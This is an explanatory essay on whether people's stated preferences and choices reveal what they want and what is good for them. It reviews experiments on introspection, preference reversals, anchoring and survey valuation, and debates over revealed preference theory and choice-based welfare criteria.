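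The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who had used only one lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent by chance.

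Morris and colleagues then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed observers another person's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own. The observers had seen every choice, so general theories and inference from behaviour cannot easily explain why the choosers did better. Choosers may have had private theories about themselves, such as "I never mind a small kitchen", but observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than others, which counts against at least some versions of that idea.

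The results surprised decision researchers. A group of 147 had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had reached a much gloomier conclusion about choosing schools. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test scores. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.52, and across the paper's four studies the average ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16 to 21 percent of decisions. A sample of only parents did no better than the general sample.

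Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would score below 1 on this test, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, and found an average correlation of 0.79. Real participants scored well below that. But the simulated people never chose carelessly and always weighed every feature, so real people with perfect self-knowledge might also score below 0.79.

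The two papers also differ partly because they used different methods. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, so participants scored well if they knew which features mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people, one feature at a time, so a sample scored well if, for example, the people who said they cared most about graduation rates were the ones who really did. The same sample could do well on one test and badly on the other.

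Cash and Oppenheimer also fitted the same kind of model to everyone. Some of the replies to Newell and Shanks had warned that people who use a shortcut the researcher's model leaves out may report it accurately and still seem to lack insight. Even so, a better model may not remove the whole problem. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice with 471 participants, also reported limited awareness, although 27 choices per person is few for estimating the weights of nine features.

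Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and displayed the relevant features on every trial. They tested only whether people know how much they care about size compared with quiet, not whether they would notice that sunshine or the order of viewing had swayed them. Their results are therefore compatible with much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence, because people can know fairly well how they weigh the things they consider and still be unaware of influences they never considered.

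People's knowledge of the things they consider is usually more important for learning what they want. An observer who asks the flat-hunter how much she cares about space and commuting time will probably learn something he could not easily infer from her choices. He should still compare her answers with what she does, especially if he asks about choices she made long ago or without much attention.

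### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for reasons before they choose can also change what they choose and leave them less satisfied with it. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson, Douglas Lisle and colleagues asked students to evaluate art prints and humorous posters, then choose one to take home. Before choosing, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked the posters. These students were more likely than the others to take a humorous poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

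Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons focus on what is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is beautiful, so the reasons that come to mind may favour the humorous poster even if the student likes the painting more. She then adjusts her preference to fit her reasons. After a few weeks, her original taste returns and the poster no longer suits her.

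The satisfaction ratings support this account, but people may also tire of jokes faster than paintings. In that case, thinking about reasons still led the students to choose posters they would enjoy less, but not because it made them overlook a lasting preference. The study also concerns a single, cheap purchase in which taste matters more than facts. Someone comparing mortgages would benefit much more from writing down her reasons.

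In the poster study, the reasons students gave helped determine which poster they took home, although those reasons may have had little to do with what the students liked at first. If the flat-hunter had to justify each option before deciding, she might likewise talk herself into the larger flat, because size is easier to defend than a feeling of being at home. These results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of Nisbett and Wilson's thesis, in which people invent explanations only after they choose, because such explanations could not affect the choice.

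## Do people give stable answers when asked what they want?

If the flat-hunter prefers the small flat, she should choose it over the large one and be willing to pay more rent for it. Choosing a flat and naming a rent are both ways of ranking the two, so a settled preference should produce the same order. But people's answers often depend on how they are asked, on numbers they have just seen, and on whether they expect to pay. These effects vary greatly in size, and some of the best known look much weaker in later studies.

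### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People who choose the safer of two bets often put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested it with pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
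| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, asking more for the riskier one. The table shows how the answers divided across six pairs.

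| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could produce this pattern. Call the shares in the top row a and b, and those in the bottom row c and d. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, but sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. It follows that

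p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

With the figures in the table, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits the data. The calculation assumes that slips are equally common for every student and every pair, so it does not exclude all kinds of error. However, students reported equally strong preferences for their chosen bets whether or not they later reversed, so they do not seem to have been indifferent.

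Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, then adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare the odds directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The size of the prizes affected the students' prices, but the size of the possible losses did not. The reverse was true of their choices.

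In that experiment, the students named the most they would pay for a bet rather than the least they would accept for it. They put much lower prices on the riskier bets, and reversals became less common, though they still occurred mainly in the predicted direction.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained 14 students individually and let them play for money. After a student named his selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined a counteroffer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise he played it. Under this rule, his best strategy was to name exactly what the bet was worth to him. Six of the students still reversed at every opportunity, and another five sometimes did.

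Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who chose the safer of two bets three times. He priced that bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. So his answers were fairly stable as long as the question stayed the same. An observer who saw only his choices might have concluded that he clearly preferred the safer bet, but his prices would have led to the opposite conclusion.

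The effect also appears in people other than students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that casino patrons in Las Vegas reversed their preferences, including between bets that would lose them money on average.

### An attempt to make the effect go away

Many economists doubted that these results had anything to do with economic behaviour. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered explanations such as weak incentives, confusion and distrust of psychologists, and changed the method to remove them. But the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015).

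A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a third option, a sum of cash. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the riskier one at $7. The researchers then let her choose between each bet and $5 for certain:

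- If she takes the $5 over the riskier bet, she has overpriced that bet, because she said it was worth $7 to her.
- If she takes the safer bet over the $5, she has underpriced that bet.
- If she takes the riskier bet over the $5, and the $5 over the safer bet, her choices run in a circle, since she has already chosen the safer bet over the riskier one.

Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices. In roughly two thirds, the person had overpriced the riskier bet and priced the safer one consistently. Tversky and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking. They think people give more weight to payoffs when answering in money. People show a similar reversal with delayed payments, often choosing a smaller, earlier sum but putting a higher price on a larger,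 later one.

This diagnosis does not show that choices are a better guide than prices to what she wants, because a price counts as too high in the test only because it disagrees with a choice. Anyone who collects preferences has to decide which kind of question to trust, including companies that ask people either to score an AI model's answers one at a time or to pick the better of two.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

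The price a person names also depends on whatever number they have in mind at the time. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment in which 55 business students considered six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. Some of the purchases were real.

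The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because people knew which product they valued more, but the general level of their prices depended on an irrelevant number. In other experiments, they paid people to listen to unpleasant noises. Those who first considered a high payment demanded more than those who first considered a low one, although both groups demanded more for longer noises.

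Later researchers mostly found weaker anchoring effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors hardly affected what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect in a large experiment with wine when participants could plainly see that the starting price was random.

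A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect overall, with an average correlation of a little under 0.3 between the anchor and the price. At that level, an anchor would account for less than a tenth of the variation in what people say they will pay. The correlations in the original product experiment ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5.

In some conditions, anchors do influence the prices people say they would pay, but a threefold difference for a keyboard is not typical. Anchors may have more influence when people take them as hints about what a product normally costs. A buyer who does not know the price of keyboards has good reason to look for such hints, so an anchor's effect on her answer does not always mean that her preferences are arbitrary.

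If people rank products sensibly but don't know what they would pay for them, as the original results suggest, an observer can learn more by asking which of two products they prefer than by asking for a price.

### What people would pay, and what they do pay

Governments sometimes need to put a value on things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. One method, called contingent valuation, is to ask people in a survey how much they would pay to protect them. The method became especially controversial after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because such surveys could affect how much a polluter owed in damages.

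People tend to say they would pay more than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues found a similar average of 2.6 across 28 studies in 2005, but the median was only 1.35. Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu combined 132 studies in 2018 and also found a median of about 1.4.

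The average and the median differ so much because a few studies found very large overstatements. For example, if five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8, the median would be 1.35 and the average 2.61. In a typical comparison, people exaggerate by about a third. But a government that runs one survey does not know whether its result is typical, so it cannot reliably correct the answers by dividing them by 1.35.

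These ratios also rely on the assumption that real payments show what people think something is worth. That is reasonable for a box of chocolates, but less so for a public good such as a nature reserve, which people can enjoy even if they leave others to pay for it. Someone who values the reserve at $50 may give $20 and hope that her neighbours give the rest. In that case, part of the gap between her answer and her payment arises because she paid less than the reserve is worth to her.

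### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The amount people say they would pay for a good should also depend on how much of it they would get. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil.

| Birds saved | Average stated payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
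| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The average payment rose by only 10 percent when the number of birds was a hundred times larger. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and express how strongly they feel about it, so the number of birds has little effect on their answer. This resembles the duration neglect in people's memories of pain. Another suggestion is that people are naming a suitable donation to a good cause, in which case $80 may be some evidence of their concern for wildlife but very little evidence of the value of a bird.

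Defenders of surveys point out that the questionnaire also gave the numbers as shares of the bird population, from much less than 1 percent to about 2 percent, so respondents may reasonably have thought of all three as small. People could also value the first 2,000 birds more than the next 2,000, but that would explain the whole result only if the last 180,000 birds were worth almost nothing to them.

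Richard Carson reviewed the evidence in 1997 and found that in most surveys that tested for scope, people offered detectably more for a larger amount. He argued that the failures tended to come from poor designs, such as vague descriptions or short interviews in shopping centres. In 2012, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train replied that the increase also has to be of a plausible size. If one group would pay $50 for a first improvement, and another group that already has it would pay $40 for a second, then a third group should offer about $90 for both together. Few surveys have included this test.

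### When the answer might count

Carson and the economist Theodore Groves argue that many surveys give people no reason to answer carefully. People who think nobody will act on their answers lose nothing by saying whatever they like. If they think their answers might affect a policy they would have to pay for, they have a reason to consider the cost. The format of the question also affects their incentives. When people vote for or against one proposal at a stated cost, they do best by voting for the outcome they prefer. If they are asked how much they would pay instead, they can exaggerate to make the project more likely.

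In an experiment published in 2014, Carson, Groves and List tested whether people vote differently when their vote could have an effect. Groups at a sports-card show voted on whether all their members should pay for something that everyone would then receive. The researchers told some groups that the vote was hypothetical and others that it had a stated chance of being binding. People voted much the same way whenever that chance was above zero, but differently when the vote could have no effect.

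Robert Johnston compared a survey with a real referendum on a public water supply in a Rhode Island village. The survey asked residents how they would vote at a stated cost to their households, and the results were close to those of the official vote. The residents were unusually well prepared to answer because they knew the issue well and expected a real decision. The comparison is evidence that surveys can work in such conditions, but it doesn't show that a survey about distant wildlife would work equally well.

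### Do people build preferences or discover them?

Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 article that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. A person facing an unfamiliar question works out an answer from whatever the question makes prominent, such as a prize, a price or a picture of a bird. A different question leads her to a different answer, and neither answer is a distorted report of a preference she already had.

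Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to get rid of preference reversals, proposed an alternative in 1996 called the discovered preference hypothesis. He thought that people do have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and good incentives to learn to act on them. He expected their first answers to be impulsive and full of mistakes, and later answers to be more consistent and closer to what they want.

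Both theories predict unstable answers at first, but they differ about what should happen with practice. If people are discovering a preference, they should settle on the same answers wherever they start. If they are building one, their final answers may depend on their early ones, or on what they see other people do.

Some evidence favours Plott's view. Collins and James report that James Cox and Grether reduced reversals in 1996 by having people price bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, reversals in the expected direction were no more common than reversals in the opposite direction. Other researchers have reduced reversals by using people's inconsistent answers to take money from them. After a few losses, people mostly lowered their prices for the riskier bets and kept their choices the same, which fits the finding that overpricing is the main cause of reversals.

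However, people can become consistent without learning anything about themselves. In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported that participants in repeated auctions for bets tended to move their offers towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Someone who offers $6 because the last price was $6 may be learning what others will pay, not what the bet is worth to her. When Ariely and colleagues had people bid against each other to listen to noises, bids also became more alike within each group, but groups that started from a high anchor settled on higher prices than groups that started from a low one.

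A reasonable reading of this evidence is that people discover some preferences through experience and form others when asked. Someone who has eaten a hundred apples and a hundred oranges knows which she likes more, and a confusing question might make her misreport that preference but wouldn't change it. If she is asked for the first time how much she would pay to save 20,000 birds, she probably has no amount to report. She may still have a relevant preference, such as wanting the birds to survive if it costs her little, but nothing in her mind sets the amount at $78 rather than $40.

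A preference can also be partly settled. The flat-hunter may know that she would pay something extra for a shorter commute but not double the rent, yet have no definite limit within that range. If asked for a single figure, she would draw on what she already knows to rule out some answers, but she would have to make up the exact number, and an anchor could easily affect it.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

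If inconsistent answers are mistakes, people should want to correct them when they notice them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with 11 of the students who had played for money. They explained the inconsistency and, if a student would not change his answers, described how someone could exploit it. In the published interview, the student's last set of prices meant he would pay 550 points for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer one, which he preferred, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points and own neither bet, and the cycle could start again.

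Six of the students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the cycle of trades. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. Because the researchers pressed harder and harder, some of those who gave in may only have wanted to end the argument.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed an experiment that put less pressure on people. They first asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The researchers could then use a selected rule to make a choice for the participant that affected how much money the participant received. Participants selected standard rules of rational choice about 85 percent of the time, and the opposites of those rules, which the researchers had included to detect confusion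 or a wish to please, about 10 percent of the time.

The participants then chose between lotteries. In one example from the study, a participant could choose among three:

- black, a 20 percent chance of $10
- gray, a 40 percent chance of $6
- white, a 20 percent chance of $7

A woman choosing between black, gray and white took black. Later, when she could choose only between black and gray, she took gray. This breaks the rule that removing an option she did not want should not change her choice. White is plainly worse than black, so its presence may have made black look more attractive.

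Selecting a rule did not make people any more likely to follow it. When participants broke a rule they had selected, the researchers showed them the rule and their choices side by side. The participants could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the violations of each rule. It leaves out the few cases in which they did both or made changes that didn't resolve the inconsistency.

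| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Choose the same way when the question returns | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Take the lottery with better chances throughout | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
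| Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| All rules | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the revised choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Participants were much more likely to change their choices than to give up the rule, but they left more than a third of the violations unchanged. Tiredness may be one reason. They left 31 percent of violations unchanged at the first opportunity to revise under a given rule and 40 percent at the last, although that difference could be due to chance.

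People might also change their choices just because they are shown a rule. The opposite rules help test for this, because nobody should want to revise a sensible choice to fit an absurd rule. In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the rule about mixing lotteries, which economists call independence. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of violations, both for independence and for its opposite. These changes are therefore not evidence that people regard violating independence as a mistake.

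Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original laboratory data rule by rule, using statistical methods that account for each participant making many choices. Participants revised their choices to fit the real rule clearly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, the one about removing an unchosen option and the one that A should beat C. In a new online study with 451 participants, they confirmed the result for removing an unchosen option, but the effects were smaller.

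For some of the other rules, there are too few laboratory data to settle the question. For example, there were only seven cases in which participants broke the opposite of the rule about choosing the same way twice, so even a large difference would be hard to detect. People may also fail to see why their choices break the more complicated rules, which is the explanation Bayle and colleagues favour. If so, people who refuse to revise a choice have not always thought it through and decided to defend it.

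Experiments of this kind also teach people something before asking them to reconsider. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the two main approaches as involving some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck introduce the rules in the abstract, while other researchers confront people with arguments about their choices. When Steven Humphrey and Nadine-Yasmin Kruse confronted people with such arguments about the independence rule, violations persisted, as they had in a similar 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky.

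The revisions show that many people want some of their choices to be consistent and will change them when they notice a conflict. This helps an observer, who can ask about a contradiction instead of guessing which answer to believe. But the revised answer may not be what the person wanted from the start. The participant in the lottery example could satisfy the rule by taking black both times or gray both times, and the rule gives her no reason to choose one over the other. She may be discovering a preference or forming one for the first time. The experiments with altered political answers showed that people can also come to hold a preference because they have defended it.

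### When to rely on a stated preference

People's answers are more trustworthy when the choice is familiar, particularly if they have lived with the consequences of similar choices. A tenant who has had both an hour-long commute and a ten-minute one can say more about how she ranks them than someone who has always worked from home. List and Gallet's results partly fit this idea, because hypothetical bias was smaller for private goods, which people are used to buying, than for public ones. But people also can't leave others to pay for their private goods, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

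A question with consequences is most useful when people know the options but might otherwise exaggerate or answer without much thought. Consequences cannot create a preference that a person lacks. The students reversed their preferences even though real money gave them good reason to answer carefully.

A more direct check is to compare survey estimates of a good's value with estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to visit a lake. In 1996, Carson and colleagues collected 616 such comparisons and found that the survey estimates were on average about 11 percent lower. This is encouraging for surveys, but a small average difference can hide large differences in both directions. The comparisons also cover only goods whose value can be estimated from behaviour, which excludes goods such as the survival of birds that people will never see.

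The flat-hunter's friend could use the same approach by asking which flat she would choose at the current rents, then how much the rent on the large flat would have to rise before she switched to the small one. On another day he could start from a high rent and lower it. If she ranks the flats the same way each time, her answers probably reflect a lasting preference rather than his wording. If her answers change, her preference is weak or not fully formed, and he should not treat her first answer as final.

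Even if her answers all agree, they may share a mistake, because she would base them all on the same forecasts of her happiness.

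## Do choices show what is good for the chooser?

Suppose the flat-hunter picks the large flat no matter how her friend words the question. An economist would normally conclude that she prefers it and is better off with it. The first conclusion depends on what she believes about the flats, and the second depends on whether people prefer what is good for them. Some economists try to avoid both problems by making choice the standard for what is good for the chooser.

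### Preference without psychology

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to rid economics of utility because most economists thought nobody could measure it. He wanted to explain people's purchases using only rules about their behaviour, an approach now known as revealed preference theory. Under his main rule, a consistency condition, a person who chooses A when B is available does not choose B when A is available.

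An observer can check this condition without questioning anyone. In an invented example, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have bought 6 apples and 2 pears for the same money. The next week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys 6 apples and 2 pears for $14, although 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost only $8. She has broken the condition because each week she could have bought the other week's basket but chose not to.

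Three options are enough to produce more complicated conflicts. Suppose a woman chooses her lunch as follows:

| On the menu | She chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup, salad | Soup |
| Salad, sandwich | Salad |
| Soup, sandwich | Sandwich |
| Soup, salad, sandwich | Soup |

A diner might choose soup over a sandwich when the menu also includes salad, but choose the sandwich over soup when it doesn't. No single ranking of the three lunches would fit both choices.

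In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's condition to exclude longer circles of choices. He showed that someone who meets the stronger condition buys as if she were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, which gave a programme originally meant to do without utility a method for calculating it. Economists now fit utility functions to past choices to predict new ones.

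However, a choice can be consistent and still be bad for the chooser. For example, someone might choose an hour-long commute every time and regret it every time.

### The missing beliefs

An inconsistent choice can also be sensible. In a 1993 article, the economist Amartya Sen imagined a distant acquaintance inviting you to tea. You accept rather than go home. But if the acquaintance offers you tea or cocaine, you go home. You have chosen tea over going home, then gone home when tea was available, which breaks Samuelson's condition. You went home because of what you learned about your host from the second offer, not because you changed your mind about tea.

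The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to an observer who knows the chooser's beliefs. In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be wrong about her preferences and predict her next meal badly. According to Berneman's *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Hausman concluded in 2000 that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it.

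An example shows why this matters for deciding what is good for someone. Suppose a patient refuses a drug because it might have a side effect, though relief from her pain would be worth 10 points to her. She refuses whenever her estimate of the risk, multiplied by how bad the side effect would be in points, is more than 10. The true risk is 5 percent.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk she believes in | 20% | 5% |
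| Badness of the side effect, to her | 60 | 300 |
| Expected cost as she sees it | 12 | 15 |
| Expected cost at the true risk | 3 | 15 |

Both patients refuse, so a doctor cannot tell from the refusal alone which one he is talking to. Explaining the true risk would change the first patient's mind, but he should leave the second alone.

### The case for staying with choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave an uncompromising defence of choice in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models make predictions only about choices, so evidence about brains or feelings cannot refute them. In their view, when economists say a policy raises someone's welfare, economists mean only that she would choose its result. They also thought economists should not act like therapists and try to improve what people want.

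In a comment on a draft, published by Econlib (2006), the commentator agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer that if two fields study different things, a finding in one cannot contradict the other, just as a study of cats cannot refute a theorem about prime numbers. But the commentator thought they came close to winning the argument by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* objects that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because parts of it have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

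Defining "better off" as "has what she would choose" does little harm in a science that only aims to predict behaviour, but it causes trouble when a government acts on it. A proof that a policy makes people better off in this sense gives them no reason to expect to be glad of the policy.

Thoma (2021) gives a more moderate defence in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She concedes that economists need to know something about what goes on in people's heads, but only to describe the options as the chooser sees them. Sam mistook wasabi for avocado cream, so an economist should describe her as choosing avocado cream over an empty spoon. The economist can then still treat her preferences as nothing more than patterns in her choices.

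Thoma also argues that economists benefit from leaving the mental processes behind choices unexamined. Their theories then apply to people who decide in very different ways, and do not fail when psychologists revise their views. Beck replies that economists can have these advantages while still treating preferences as mental states. They can define a preference by what it does, such as producing certain choices when combined with certain beliefs, without saying how the brain makes this happen.

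Thoma's answer works well for prediction, but it helps less with judging what is good for Sam, because the spoonful she got was wasabi. To know that it was bad for her, the observer has to compare the option as she saw it with the option as it was. The same is true of the flat-hunter, who chose a large flat and was less happy in it than she expected.

There are also practical reasons to rely on choices. People usually know more about their own circumstances than an official does, and an official who overrules them may be mistaken or have interests of his own. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), the economist B. Douglas Bernheim discusses two alternatives, recovering people's hidden goals from their imperfect choices and measuring well-being directly. He thinks both have serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare in terms of choice.

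### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked out how to judge a person's welfare from her choices when those choices conflict. They think a planner should follow her choices because they are hers, not because they are evidence of a hidden preference. Their criterion ranks A above B if, in all the choices that count as relevant to her welfare, she never chooses B when A is available.

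"All the choices" includes choices she makes under different conditions, such as after seeing a different number or with a different option as the default. To separate these conditions from features of the options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else decides for her. A car's colour is a feature because it stays the same whoever decides, so a planner who has to give her a red car or a green one can ask which she would take. The number she saw just before choosing is a condition of her choice, because the car is the same without it.

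The lunch choices above follow the pattern of one of their examples. The woman never chooses salad when she could have soup, so soup ranks above salad. She never chooses the sandwich when she could have salad, so salad ranks above the sandwich. But she has chosen soup over the sandwich and the sandwich over soup, so the criterion leaves these two unranked and gives no guidance to a planner who has to bring her one or the other.

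Such a ranking has gaps, but it cannot run in a circle. Suppose it placed soup above salad, salad above the sandwich, and the sandwich above soup. Then she could not choose any lunch from a menu of all three, because she never chooses a lunch when one ranked above it is available. Since she does choose one, the ranking cannot contain a circle. The proof requires a record of what she chooses from the full menu, because her choices from the three pairs alone do form a circle.

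Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a choice counts, their criterion never ranks another available option above the one the person chose. They also prove that any other criterion with this property leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

The criterion can leave wide gaps in its ranking when an arbitrary number affects what people will pay. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number and up to $50 after thinking of a high one. The criterion ranks the keyboard above $15 and below $60, but does not rank it against $30. If the number she thought of moved her limit only from $34 to $36, the gap would almost close. If it had no effect, the criterion would give the same ranking as standard economics.

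A gap can also be the right result. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that taking nothing is best for him, since he chose it from the largest selection, or equally that strawberry is best, since he chose it whenever the decision was simple enough to think about. His choices support both views, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other.

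### Who decides which choices count?

The rankings depend heavily on which choices the analyst leaves out. Removing a choice from the record can only add rankings, because each ranking then has to agree with fewer choices. If an analyst disregards the woman's choice between soup and the sandwich, perhaps because she made it in a hurry, soup ranks above the sandwich and the gap disappears.

Temptation makes it especially hard to tell from choices what is good for the chooser. Suppose a student decides on Sunday to study on Monday evening, but when Monday evening comes, she chooses her phone. Some people would count only Sunday's choice, because she made it at a distance from the temptation. Others would count only Monday's, because that was when she could properly appreciate what she was giving up. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices cannot settle the matter. Letting her choose which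 of the two should count would not settle it either, because she would have to do so on Sunday or earlier, again at a distance from the temptation.

A person's usual choices can also be a poor guide to what is good for her, because she may choose best under unusual conditions. For example, she may understand her pension options only when an adviser explains them in a particular way, and this may happen only once in her life.

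Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices in which the person misunderstood what was available. For example, some American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road and are hit by cars coming from the right, but their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Evidence of misunderstanding can be a simple test of what the person knew, her statement that she overlooked something, or a finding about the brain. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated use of an addictive drug makes part of the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when the user meets cues linked to the drug. They would therefore judge a user's welfare by the choices she makes away from those cues.

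This rule is sensible for false beliefs about traffic but harder to apply to false beliefs about feelings. Bernheim and Rangel count incorrectly forecasting the consequences of a choice as one way a person can misunderstand her options. If consequences include feelings, projection bias and other forecasting errors make a great many choices suspect, including the flat-hunter's. She relies on the same forecasts each time she compares the flats, so excluding her mistaken choices would leave no choices to rank the flats by. If consequences do not include feelings, her choices still count, and the criterion ranks the large flat higher because she never takes the small one when she could have the large one.

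The criterion works well for finding choices that contradict each other, but it can't detect an error that affects all of them in the same way. For people with severe dementia, whose choices may all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can decide properly. For the flat-hunter, we might similarly use the choices of people who have lived in both kinds of flat, provided they remember both fairly.

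### Finding the mistakes

The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin are more hopeful about using choices to identify mistakes, if the observer assumes something about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row, and a man chooses a bet that pays $10 if the next toss is tails over one that pays $12 if it is heads. If he cares only about the money, he must think tails is more likely, or he would take the larger prize. Because the coin is fair, the observer can infer from this one choice both what he believes and that he is wrong.

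The assumption is essential, because if the man enjoys betting on tails, he has made no mistake. We can reasonably assume that people betting on coins want the money, but nobody can make such a simple assumption about what people want from flats, jobs and marriages, where mistakes do the most harm. Köszegi and Rabin themselves argue that choices alone cannot identify preferences, and machine learning researchers have since proved a similar result about separating values from mistakes.

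Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a deeper objection in 2016, arguing that economists who try to correct for people's mistakes picture each person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a fallible mind. In this picture, removing lapses of attention, memory and self-control would leave the chooser's consistent preferences. But psychologists have found no such chooser, and economists have not explained how one would form its preferences.

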